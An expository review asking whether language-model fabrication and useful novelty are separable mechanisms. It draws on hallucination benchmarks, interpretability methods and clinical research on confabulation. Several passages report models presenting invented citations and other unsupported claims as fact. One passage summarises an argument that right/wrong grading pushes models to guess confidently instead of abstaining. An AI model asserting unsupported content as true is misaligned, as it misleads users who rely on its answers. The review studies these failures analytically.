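# Are fabrication and useful novelty separable mechanisms in language models?

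## Fabrication, useful novelty and what it would mean for them to be separable

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing. It answers questions, summarises documents, writes code and makes up stories by producing likely continuations of text. It sometimes states falsehoods, often as confidently as it states facts. It also sometimes produces something new and good, such as a plot, a proof or a hypothesis worth testing. Researchers disagree about whether the falsehoods and the inventions come from the same mechanism. If they do, training a model to stop stating falsehoods will also make it less inventive. Otherwise, developers could remove the falsehoods and keep the inventions.

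### One string, two requests

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a journal article that a character, a marine biologist, might have published in 1987. The model supplies an author, title, journal and volume number. The article doesn't exist, but the citation is what the novelist wanted. The next day a doctoral student asks the same model for a real source on the same subject, gets the identical citation, and wastes an afternoon looking for the article.

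In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown describes a real case like the student's. Bown asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It answered "the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The part after the colon comes from a different paper about evolution, so it was relevant but wrong.

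Three terms distinguish these cases. Fabrication is content presented as fact but unsupported by the world, the prompt or any supplied evidence. Useful novelty is new content that fits the task because it is correct, it works, or the prompt permits invention, as with fiction and hypotheses. False assertion is the act of presenting unsupported content as true. The novelist received useful novelty. The model gave the student a fabrication and, in doing so, made a false assertion. If the model had offered the line as a guess at what such a paper might be called, it would not have made a false assertion, but the guess would have been of little use to the student.

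*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) formalises this dependence on the request. A model receives an input x and produces an output containing a set of claims. An evaluator fixes a reference world, which is whatever counts as true for the task, and a policy for which source takes precedence when two conflict. A function truth(x, c) then labels each claim c true, false or unknown, and the output "hallucinates" if at least one claim is false. In the paper's opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher would mark this reply wrong, while someone working on general question answering would mark it right.

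For the novelist the reference world is the book, and for the student it is the publication record. The function needs x as an argument because a detector that reads only the output must classify the line the same way in both cases. Anything inside a model that separates the two cases must therefore represent more than the words. It could represent the context (what the request permits) or the support (whether the line has any basis). The novelist and the student differ in context. To isolate support, one would keep the student's request fixed and compare a real article with an invented one. A model needs both kinds of information to get both comparisons right, so an experiment that varies only one of them tests half of the ability.

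Lucky guesses pose a further difficulty. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, discusses a patient who has no access to his own biography but states his age correctly by chance. Bernecker concludes that falsity cannot define confabulation, the clinical term for a false memory that a person produces without meaning to deceive, usually after brain damage. He defines it instead by its causal history, in which the apparent memory does not depend in the right way on an earlier representation. A model can likewise guess a citation that turns out to exist. That citation is not a fabrication, but the process that produced it may be the same one that produced the false citations. Error counts therefore understate how often that process runs.

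### The dispute over words

"Hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where, according to Liu and colleagues, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. It later came to cover summaries with unsupported passages, and then almost any fluent error. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why some writers prefer the clinical term "confabulation". Confabulation involves no perception, so the term does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences. Using it is more considerate towards people with mental illness and carries no hint of malice. Confabulation also happens in healthy people, who fill gaps in ordinary memories without noticing.

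Others prefer the term "fabrication". *AI Hallucinations* (2024) recommends "fact fabrication" among its alternatives, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of researchers' views in which 40.46% preferred "fabrication". Sui and colleagues report the objection that the word can imply intent, but this report uses it without that implication.

Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and define "confabulation" in their own technical sense, as an error that persists however the question is reworded. "Confabulation" therefore has at least two meanings across papers, and neither quite matches the clinical one.

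### How a model produces and withholds a claim

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Bown's illustration is "the tail that wags the", where "dog" is very likely but not the only permissible continuation. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it and repeats. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability is

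p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it over less likely tokens. It is tempting to treat temperature as a dial running from truth to invention. But Communications of the ACM's *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, an opinion column, points out that a model can produce false output at low temperature too, whenever the wrong token has the higher score. Turning the temperature down then yields the same falsehood every time.

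A stack of layers produces the scores. Each layer takes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes an altered list to the next layer. Researchers call the individual computing units neurons. A base model has had only next-token training. A post-trained model has had further training on worked answers, human ratings or automatic marking, and most of its habits of hedging and refusing form during this stage. Marking can also work against those habits. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that marking answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", turns the base model's unavoidable errors into confident ones.

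Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 70% confidence are right. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Neither adds knowledge. Liu and colleagues imagine a web-navigation program whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it may report low confidence about how to proceed. This avoids a false assertion, but the form is still not sent.

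Published error rates often mix these things up. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep such errors apart from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. Their remedy is to ask each failed question again in other words, with other instructions and at other temperatures:

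- If any version brings out the right answer, they label the original error a semantic illusion.
- If no version does, and the model never voices doubt, they label it a confabulation.
- If no version does, but the model voices doubt at least once, they label it expressed uncertainty and do not count it as hallucination.

Each question had 30 paraphrases, and the labels settled after about ten. Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models. The detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident error, and the mitigation methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This difference matters for filtering out fabrication because the model can produce the right answer in a semantic illusion, which gives a filter something to compare the wrong answer with. For a confabulation, the filter can at best detect that the model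 has no right answer. The labels are provisional, since testing another paraphrase can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not the reverse. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model cannot produce the right answer.

Researchers use probes and steering to study a model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that they train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and observe how the output changes. Ablation is a blunter intervention that disables components or overwrites their activity. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses both ablation and steering to imitate aphasia,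 the loss of language after brain injury, and likens ablation to tampering with hardware and steering to tampering with software. In that paper, the effects of steering carried over to other tasks better than those of ablation.

### Three hypotheses

On the one-mechanism hypothesis, fabrication and useful novelty are the same process responding to different requests, so anything that weakens the process reduces both. People who defend model errors as a creative resource rely on a similar idea. Bown reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called hallucinations a good thing because GPT's strength lies in its creativity. Sui and colleagues, who measured how story-like false answers are, suggest that the tendency to confabulate may be closely tied to the ability to write coherent narrative. They also cite other researchers who expect any cure for confabulation to reduce creativity.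 More tentatively, the *Communications of the ACM* column expresses hope that hallucinated output might yield new artistic themes, drugs and proteins, but it leaves open how much of that output should be called creative.

*Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)* (Pilcher and Tütüncü, 2025) is the most literal attempt to exploit the resource. Pilcher and Tütüncü trained a small open model on 5,000 surreal prompts and answers, one of which describes the taste of a supernova, and showed the result to ten early users. Several said that the output nudged their own ideas in new directions. The study had no quantitative measure or comparison group. It also amplified fiction, since nobody would mistake the supernova description for fact, so the users' remarks are evidence that invention is valuable, which was hardly in doubt. Pilcher and Tütüncü themselves propose separate, clearly labelled imaginative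 and factual modes.

Bown rejects the idea that error is the price of creativity, and does so on psychological grounds. Creative work is a search, and a search needs something to generate candidates and something to evaluate them. Brainstorming sessions separate the two on purpose by postponing judgement. People can also let their imagination run without mistaking it for fact. Carried over to models, this is the hypothesis of a shared generator with a separate check: one process produces candidate content, and another decides whether and how to put it forward. It predicts that developers can improve the check, and so reduce false assertion, at little cost to useful novelty. The invented article is still available when the novelist asks. (Bown doubted that GPT-4 contained the whole arrangement and left the final evaluation to the user, but that is a judgement about a model several generations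 old.)

How much useful novelty is lost when a check suppresses fabrication depends on what the check measures. A correct but unpublished conjecture, like a false citation, has no support in the record. A check that reacts to unfamiliarity will suppress both, while one that tracks support can let the conjecture through, labelled as a conjecture.

Under the hypothesis of separate generators, fabrication and useful novelty come from different processes from the start, so an intervention could remove either without affecting the other. The example of the identical string is awkward for this hypothesis, because the same article title would need two origins, with the context determining which one applies. That is possible, since models do use different neurons for different kinds of task, but someone who holds this view would need to explain why inventing a title for a novelist and inventing one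 for a student are different kinds of task. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) does separate the two, calling creativity deliberate and hallucination unintended, with a grey zone for creative writing. But its criterion is what the designer or the user wants, which is compatible with any underlying mechanism.

| Result of an intervention | One mechanism | Shared generator, separate check | Separate generators |
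|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication falls as far as it can | Useful novelty falls too | Useful novelty barely changes | Useful novelty barely changes |
| Damage lowers useful novelty at its source | Fabrication falls too | Fabrication falls too | Fabrication need not change |
| After successful suppression, researchers look inside for unsupported candidates | Few candidates of any kind | Candidates still form, and the check holds them back | Unsupported candidates no longer form |

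### Why correlation is not enough

If the more inventive of fifty models also fabricated more, that would not show whether one mechanism produces both. One mechanism would create that pattern, but so would a shared generator followed by a check of fixed strength, because a more productive generator would send more fabrications and more useful ideas to the check, and more of both would pass. Separate generators would also create it if a third factor, such as a permissive style of post-training, encouraged both. The absence of a correlation would be equally inconclusive, because larger models may store more facts and produce better ideas, which alone could hide a shared mechanism.

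Neuropsychologists met the same problem when they tried to infer the structure of the mind from brain injuries. *Double Dissociation* (Davies) sets out their reasoning. If two abilities fail together, they may share a component, or they may depend on separate but neighbouring tissue that a single stroke destroyed. If only one fails, which is called a single dissociation, the lost ability may just have been harder. For example, the fact that a patient can read common words but not rare ones does not show that the brain has a separate system for each. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber asked for a double dissociation, in which one patient is impaired on task II but normal on task I, and another, with damage elsewhere, is impaired on task I but normal on task II.

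Two patients with memory disorders provide the clearest example of what a double dissociation can achieve. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory by way of short-term memory. This theory could explain patient HM, who after surgery could form no new lasting memories but could still repeat six digits, because only the later stage was damaged. But it ruled out the reverse case, which Elizabeth Warrington then found in patient KF, who could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. Psychologists replaced the theory with one that included a second route into long-term memory.

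A generator followed by a check is also a serial arrangement, so it too implies that one pattern of impairment should not occur. Damage to the check should raise false assertion and spare invention, while damage to the generator should lower both invention and fabrication. A model that lost its useful novelty but kept fabricating at the old rate would be the equivalent of patient KF, and would favour separate generators. One would still have to exclude the trivial explanation that the temperature had been lowered, which can reduce variety without removing the most probable wrong answer, even in a model with a single generator.

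*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that can rule out a single mechanism behind any two measures. Let novelty be f(p) and fabrication g(p), where p is the strength of a single process and neither function ever falls as p rises. Suppose novelty is higher and fabrication is lower under condition 2 than under condition 1. The first difference requires p to have risen and the second requires it to have fallen, so no single process of this kind can drive both measures. The argument requires versions of the model that hold the same facts, since a model with more knowledge will fabricate less for that reason alone.

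A drop in fabrication with no change in measured novelty is weaker evidence of separability than it looks. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on unconscious perception, compares a psychological measure to a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks. An unchanged reading shows unchanged pressure only if the needle never sticks. When two measures move in opposite directions, we need to assume only that the needle does not systematically move the wrong way. Most creativity tests for language models are coarse, so a finding of "no loss of creativity" may mean only that the test missed a loss.

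A double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate parts, either. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two components, but each depends more on a different one. Partial damage to either component then produces the full double dissociation. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that a change in how the brain controls and recruits its networks can also produce one.

Artificial networks allow a direct test. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes small networks that learned regular and irregular mappings and then had random connections removed. Very small networks showed double dissociations by accident, because single units had so much influence on the output. Larger ones showed only single dissociations, in which rare and irregular items were lost first. David Plaut's reading network seemed to be a counter-example, since it lost abstract words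 after damage in one place and concrete words after damage in another. Bullinaria replies that the two kinds of word relied on the two places to different degrees, and that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". In a language model, a crude intervention may likewise destroy rarely mentioned facts first. Fabrication would then rise while invention stayed intact, which would look like damage to a check against fabrication.

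*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that researchers can choose which neurons of a model to disable, whereas in people they must rely on natural injuries or coarse magnetic stimulation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report a successful experiment of this kind in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. For each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, they found the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most, overwrote their activity and tested the model on the other tasks. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Overwriting language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere, while overwriting formal-reasoning neurons lowered it by 32.0%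 on other formal-reasoning tasks and by 3.0% elsewhere. Double dissociations therefore occur in large models, at least between abilities as different as grammar and arithmetic.

Inferences from damage also assume what Davies calls subtractivity, which means that an injury can remove components but cannot add new ones. Ablation nearly meets this assumption, but further training does not, because it can add a stock refusal without changing the underlying generator.

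## Clinical studies of confabulation: source monitoring, strategic retrieval and reality filtering

Some brain injuries leave people fluently and sincerely saying things that are false. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was hospitalized after an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery wall) burst near the front of her brain. She believed she worked at the hospital as a doctor and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her. Neither woman gave up these beliefs, even though their surroundings contradicted them.

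Both were also amnesic, meaning they retained little new information. But many patients with equally poor memories never behave like this, so memory loss cannot be the whole cause. Researchers have proposed several theories of what else goes wrong, and they disagree about whether the fault is in a check on memories that is separate from the process that produces them. If it is, the brain has something like the shared generator and separate check described above, and an injury can break the check while the generator keeps running.

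### What confabulating patients say and do

Most confabulations sound ordinary. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient, CA, whose doctor asked how her illness had begun. She answered that she had had a bad sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. The answer is implausible only because CA was 67. Another patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had brought a friend to the hospital, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG's symptoms and sent MG for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In the studies the paper reviews, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. Most were habits that the patient mistook for single events.

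Clinical confabulation is therefore false but rarely inventive. The psychiatrist had in fact spent her career seeing patients, whereas the journal article that a model makes up for a student never existed. Confabulating patients therefore provide better evidence about the check than about the generator.

Clinicians have long divided confabulations into provoked ones, which come in reply to a question or a memory test, and spontaneous ones, which patients produce without prompting. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, a study from Schnider's own laboratory, used a finer division on 29 amnesic patients:

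- Intrusions are wrong words that a patient produces when recalling a word list. Nine of the 27 patients who took the test produced more than four.
- Momentary confabulations are false answers to questions. All 19 patients who took a standard confabulation questionnaire gave at least one.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations are false beliefs on which the patient acts, combined with confusion about time, place or situation. Ten patients had this form, which is also what the psychiatrist and the lawyer had.
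- Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical stories. One man of 34 claimed for weeks to be a spy, and said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him.

Intrusions were largely independent of the rest. Two of the patients who acted on false beliefs produced one intrusion or none, while three patients who never acted on false beliefs produced 7, 7 and 20. Nahum and colleagues call this a double dissociation, but it is a weak one, because they picked out the individuals after seeing the scores, and one person's score on one word list is noisy. The group averages do support it, since the number of intrusions did not separate the ten patients who acted on false beliefs from the others.

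The difference matters because intrusions are the only form of confabulation that researchers have linked to productivity. In an earlier study, Schnider's group found that patients with more intrusions were also relatively good at recalling correct words and at verbal fluency, which measures how many words a person can produce in a limited time. Someone who tries harder to retrieve words will produce more right ones and more wrong ones. Like a correlation across models, this pattern would fit either a single process or a generator with a separate check. However, Nahum and colleagues did not replicate the link. Among their patients, the correlation between intrusions and fluency for words with a given initial letter was only 0.08, and those who acted on false beliefs were no more fluent than the other amnesics.

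### Why gap-filling is not enough

According to the oldest theory, patients invent things to hide embarrassing gaps in their memory. If so, they should invent most freely when they know nothing at all. To test this, Schnider's laboratory mixed questions about real people, places and words with questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?" The right answer to these is "I don't know".

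Many confabulators say "I don't know" when asked about something that doesn't exist. In Nahum and colleagues' study, seven of the ten patients who acted on false beliefs were asked to explain 15 nonexistent items. Four of them explained none, and the one who did worst explained four. Their average of 1.0 was not reliably different from the other amnesics' 0.4. A patient who acts on false beliefs can therefore still say "I don't know". This differs from the guessing that Kalai and colleagues attribute to marking schemes, because these patients abstain when they recall nothing and go wrong when they recall something unsuitable.

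Nahum and colleagues think gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations. Across the 15 patients who took both tests, the number of invented explanations correlated at 0.69 with the number of false answers on the confabulation questionnaire. But the man with the spy stories scored highest on both. Without him, the correlation in the published patient data falls to about 0.30, which is not statistically significant in 14 people.

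Lorente-Rovira, McKenna and colleagues (2011) add a simpler objection in *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing theories. Confabulating patients are typically unaware of their memory loss or of how serious it is, so they have little reason to feel embarrassed by it.

### Source monitoring

Marcia Johnson, Carol Raye and their colleagues began with a problem that healthy people solve all the time. A person who remembers a conversation has to work out whether it took place, or whether they only planned it, dreamt it or saw it in a film. Source monitoring is this judgement about where a memory came from, and reality monitoring is the part of it that separates perceived events from imagined ones. In outline, the theory has four steps:

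1. Perceiving an event and imagining one leave different traces. A perceived event leaves more detail about place, time and meaning. An imagined one leaves more of a record of the mental work that produced it.
2. When a memory comes to mind, the person makes a quick judgement from these qualities. A vivid setting counts in favour of a real event.
3. If a mistake would be costly, the person also reasons more slowly. An encyclopedia article, *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.
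4. The person accepts the memory as an event, or assigns it to some other source.

Lorente-Rovira and colleagues describe how each step can fail. Poor encoding can leave a memory with no useful qualities to judge it by, the person may fail to retrieve the information that would settle the matter, or they may apply lax standards because of poor judgement or low motivation. The theory implies a separate check, since the same memory can pass or fail depending on how strict a standard the person applies.

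*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out to explain errors including the incorporation of fiction into fact, which leads people to present unsupported claims as true, and cryptomnesia, in which people mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own. A working record of sources would therefore help with both halves of this report's question, by showing whether an idea has support and whether it is novel.

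The source-monitoring theory of confabulation has trouble explaining patients who fail source tests yet confabulate little or not at all. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues conclude that poor source monitoring accompanies confabulation but does not cause it. They also note that source judgements depend on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, whereas confabulation usually follows damage to the underside and midline of those lobes.

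Schnider goes further and writes that source-memory tasks have no predictive value for the kind of confabulation that patients act upon. The evidence for this is weak. Schnider cites a 1997 study by Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor, which, as Nahum and colleagues describe it, compared one confabulating patient with patients who did not confabulate and found no difference in their source memory. This case shows that a source-memory deficit of the size seen in these patients does not by itself produce confabulation, but it does not show that such deficits never contribute.

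### Strategic retrieval

Source monitoring starts when a memory has already come to mind. Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa's theory starts earlier, with the search. They distinguish two kinds of retrieval. In associative retrieval a cue brings back a memory automatically, as a smell may bring back a kitchen. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and its neighbours do this work. Strategic retrieval takes over when no cue is effective. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues describe it in four stages, two before the memory comes back and two after:

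1. The person frames the problem, settling what kind of memory would answer the question.
2. General and personal knowledge narrows the search until it yields a cue that works.
3. The person evaluates the memory that the cue brings back, and accepts or rejects it.
4. The person places an accepted memory in time and space, in relation to other events.

A doctor asks a patient what she did last weekend, and the word "weekend" reminds her of a visit to a market ten years ago. A person with a healthy brain would reject this memory because it doesn't feel right or, if that feeling isn't enough, by reasoning that she has been in hospital for a month. Gilboa and Moscovitch attribute the quick "feeling of rightness" to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the midline of the frontal lobes, and the slower reasoning to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A patient with ventromedial damage accepts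 whatever memory the cue activates, so she tells the doctor she went to the market last weekend.

Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice derived a similar scheme from healthy volunteers who described their thoughts while recalling events from their lives. Their scheme has three components. Description processes specify what kind of memory the task requires. Editing processes continually check that the results of the search fit the task and one another. Mediator processes are general problem-solving procedures that test whether a result is plausible. Damage to different components should produce different kinds of confabulation. Burgess and Shallice attribute errors of time to a failure of editing, an explanation that Lorente-Rovira and colleagues consider clearer than Moscovitch's account of the fourth stage.

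Both schemes contain a check, but it is less separate from the generator than the check in source monitoring. The prefrontal cortex also directs the search, so damage there can increase both the number of wrong candidates and the chance of accepting them.

Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues tested the theory in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations* (2006). They compared four patients who confabulated spontaneously with eight who had had similar aneurysms but did not confabulate, and with 16 healthy people. One experiment used a repeated recognition task like Schnider's to measure confusion between past and present. The confusion was not specific to the confabulators. In another, participants retold fairy tales and Bible stories, and Nahum and colleagues report that the confabulators included more wrong details. In a recognition test, the confabulators also accepted lures (false items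 mixed in with true ones), even implausible ones, and their confidence did not distinguish the false items from the true ones.

A fairy tale has no date in the patient's life, so a patient who gets the story wrong has not mistaken an old event for a current one. The errors therefore suggest a more general failure to reject unsuitable material. The confidence result is also consistent with this failure. In the terms used for language models, the patients had lost calibration as well as accuracy. If every memory feels right, patients can no longer use that feeling to detect false ones.

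The confabulators also scored low on verbal fluency. This counts against the idea that confabulation is excess production, in which patients generate so much that a normal checking process misses some of the falsehoods, because such patients should be unusually fluent. However, fluency is a narrow measure, and with four patients the study could detect only large and consistent effects.

Lorente-Rovira and colleagues favour strategic retrieval as the theory best able to incorporate the others, but concede that the particular deficits it predicts, in starting a search and in suppressing wrong responses, have not appeared reliably. The test profiles of confabulators vary from study to study. Part of the difficulty is that the theory allows confabulation to begin with a bad cue, a bad search or a bad evaluation, so it will fit most patterns of test scores unless its proponents specify beforehand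 which stage a given lesion affects.

### The reality filter

Schnider's theory is narrower and concerns the patients who act on their false beliefs. It rests on a task in which a person looks at a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and says for each one whether it has already appeared. In this first run, any picture that looks familiar is a repetition. Later the person sees the same pictures in a different order and has to indicate repetitions within the new run only. Every picture now looks familiar, so to answer correctly the person has to sense whether the familiarity comes from the present run or the earlier one.

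Nahum and colleagues summarise performance in a score for temporal context confusion:

TCC = FP₂ / Hits₂ − FP₁ / Hits₁

Here Hits₁ and Hits₂ are the numbers of repetitions, out of 40, that the person correctly recognised in each run. FP₁ and FP₂ are the numbers of false positives, out of 80, which are pictures wrongly identified as repetitions. A patient with 36 hits and 2 false positives in the first run, and 30 hits and 18 false positives in the second, scores 18/30 − 2/36, or about 0.54. In the laboratory's earlier studies, healthy people and amnesics who did not confabulate scored below 0.3, and patients who acted on false beliefs scored 0.3 or more. In the 2012 study, the ten patients who acted on false beliefs averaged 0.52 and the other amnesics averaged 0.18.

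Healthy people find the task easy. Schnider's group recorded their brain activity from the scalp. In the first run, new and repeated pictures produced different signals at about 400 to 600 milliseconds, when recognition takes place. In the second run, the pictures that patients get wrong, those appearing for the first time in that run, did not evoke a negative wave over the front of the head that all the other pictures evoked at 200 to 300 milliseconds.

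Schnider infers a sequence of events from this timing. A cue activates memories, whether or not they are relevant. If a memory does not belong to the present, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes above the eyes, signals this within 300 milliseconds, which briefly inhibits activity across the cortex. The person recognises the memory only afterwards and stores it again, marked as not currently real. In patients the signal is missing, so they experience every memory as if it concerned the present. This would explain why arguing with them has so little effect, since the error occurs before they are conscious of the memory. It would also explain why some confabulating patients later remember events that they had only talked about.

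Schnider suggests that the filter grew out of a much older ability, extinction, by which an animal stops responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. In monkeys, damage to the corresponding area impairs extinction, and the area contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. The psychiatrist likewise didn't change her behaviour, even though her expectations failed to come true day after day. Nahum and colleagues tested the parallel by asking patients to predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. The disk occasionally switched faces. After a trial in which the disk failed to appear on the predicted face, the patients who acted on false beliefs stayed with that face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesics.

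The combination of this error rate and a delayed recall score correctly classified all ten of these patients and 16 of the 18 others. (The spy was not included.) But Nahum and colleagues fitted the rule to the same 28 people it classified, and a rule nearly always does worse on new patients. Changes over time are more persuasive, because a general difference between two groups of people cannot explain them. Schnider reports that individual patients stopped confabulating and regained their orientation when they recovered the ability to do the picture task.

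Schnider superimposed the lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, and found that they overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, where healthy people show peak activity during the second run. According to Schnider, every known patient with a confined lesion had damage there or in an area directly connected to it. However, damage to the wider orbitofrontal region is not sufficient. Nahum and colleagues' patient table lists orbitofrontal damage or reduced metabolism in five of the ten patients who acted on false beliefs, and orbitofrontal damage in four of the 18 who did not. Some of the other five who acted on false beliefs had diffuse injuries, for example from lack of oxygen, which the table does not localise. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain regions where damage has preceded some form of confabulation, and report that even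 spontaneous confabulation can occur without orbitofrontal damage.

Schnider's group has also influenced the filter with drugs. On a difficult version of the task, healthy people made more false positives after taking L-DOPA, which the body converts to dopamine, than after taking risperidone, which blocks dopamine. The drugs affected only false positives. This is the closest result in the clinical literature to adjusting a check while leaving memory alone, although the task used pictures in a laboratory, not beliefs.

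Reality filtering separates the check from the generator more sharply than the other theories do, since the filter has no part in choosing which memories become active. But it tests whether a memory applies now, not whether it is true. Although the psychiatrist's memories of her patients were accurate, a working filter would still have rejected them as a reason to leave therapy. The two kinds of information that a model needs, support and context, have rough counterparts here. Source monitoring concerns where a memory came from, which corresponds to support, and reality filtering concerns whether it fits the present situation, which is closer to context.

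### Temporal consciousness and motivation

Gianfranco Dalla Barba explains confabulation without assuming a separate checking process. He distinguishes two ways of being aware of things. In knowing consciousness, a person is aware of an object as one of a kind, such as a pen or a working day. In temporal consciousness, the person is aware of it as unique, such as the pen I bought last week, and places it in a personal past, present or future. Temporal consciousness still works in confabulators, but they mistake habits for unique events. CA had presumably had many sore throats and missed many days of school, and she offered one such episode as the start of her present illness. The theory explains why confabulations are so often routine and why they extend to plans for tomorrow. Nahum and colleagues object that its proponents have not devised an experiment that would test it. Lorente-Rovira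 and colleagues add that theories based on time have difficulty explaining errors of general knowledge, which have no place in a personal past.

Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that the hippocampus supports temporal consciousness and also generates confabulations when damage elsewhere disturbs its connections. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none with hippocampal lesions, and 28 further cases with a normal hippocampus. They argue that patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides are amnesic but do not confabulate. If so, losing the hippocampus removes true and false memories together, as expected if it generates both. Schnider disputes their claim, citing patients who confabulated despite extensive hippocampal damage. One of Nahum and colleagues' ten patients had lesions in both medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus. The disagreement may be about how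 complete the damage must be to prevent confabulation, and Dalla Barba and La Corte now accept that a partly damaged hippocampus can still generate confabulations.

Motivational theories have returned in a modest form. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues found that confabulating patients' false memories flatter them more than healthy people's memory errors do. They attribute this to weakened control over memory, which lets wishes influence what comes to mind. This theory explains the content of confabulations better than their occurrence, because it does not explain why control is weak. Some confabulations are also neither flattering nor consoling. One of Nahum and colleagues' patients believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly in hospital.

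Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether emotion affects the filter itself. Nineteen healthy people did the repeated picture task with pleasant and neutral photographs while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Pleasant pictures changed the frontal signal in both runs, but the additional signal that marks reality filtering was equally strong for both kinds of picture. This suggests that pleasant memories do not pass through a healthy filter more easily. It leaves open what happens when someone with brain damage remembers home rather than a photograph of a landscape. The pleasant pictures were also calmer than the neutral ones, so this was a mild test.

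### The dispute between Gilboa and Schnider

Researchers mainly disagree about what Schnider's picture task measures. Gilboa and colleagues found confusion between the two runs in patients who did not confabulate, and concluded that this confusion cannot be what distinguishes confabulators. Nahum and colleagues partly concede the point, accepting that the task score alone may be unreliable when researchers ignore how severe each patient's amnesia is. Their own best classification also needed the recall score.

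One reason may be that the formula for the score divides false positives by hits, so the same rise in false positives counts for more in a patient who recognises few pictures. Ten extra false positives add 0.25 to the score of someone with 40 hits in each run, and 0.5 to the score of someone with 20. A patient with a very poor memory could therefore cross the threshold of 0.3 without any special difficulty in telling past from present.

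The selection of patients raises another problem. Nahum and colleagues required the ten patients to be disoriented as well as to act on false beliefs. Orientation had a correlation of −0.80 with the picture-task score, one of the filter measures, so selecting disoriented patients made the group more likely to fail the task. Schnider would reply that disorientation and this form of confabulation are the same disorder. That may be right, but Nahum and colleagues assumed it when they selected their patients.

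Schnider's side also has evidence against a general failure of monitoring. If confabulators accept any unsuitable memory, they should make errors about general knowledge as well as about their own lives. Nahum and colleagues report that even patients with extremely severe reality confusion may make no errors about general knowledge. In their own sample, patients who acted on false beliefs gave more false answers about personal events than the other patients did, but the difference for general knowledge was not reliable. The errors that Gilboa and colleagues' four patients made with fairy tales might therefore come from a further deficit that those patients happened to share.

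Standard tests of executive function (the control of attention, planning and switching between tasks) also fail to separate the groups in most of Schnider's studies when the patients have similarly severe amnesia. In the 2012 data, however, the ten patients were slower than the others on a test that requires switching between two sequences, although the test did not help separate the groups further once the researchers had taken extinction errors and recall into account. The same test was the best predictor of momentary confabulations, accounting for 70% of the variation in questionnaire scores, but the sample was small and included the spy. Poor control may therefore contribute to false answers in general, while a failed filter accounts for the patients who act on them. Both sides would then be partly right, about different forms of confabulation.

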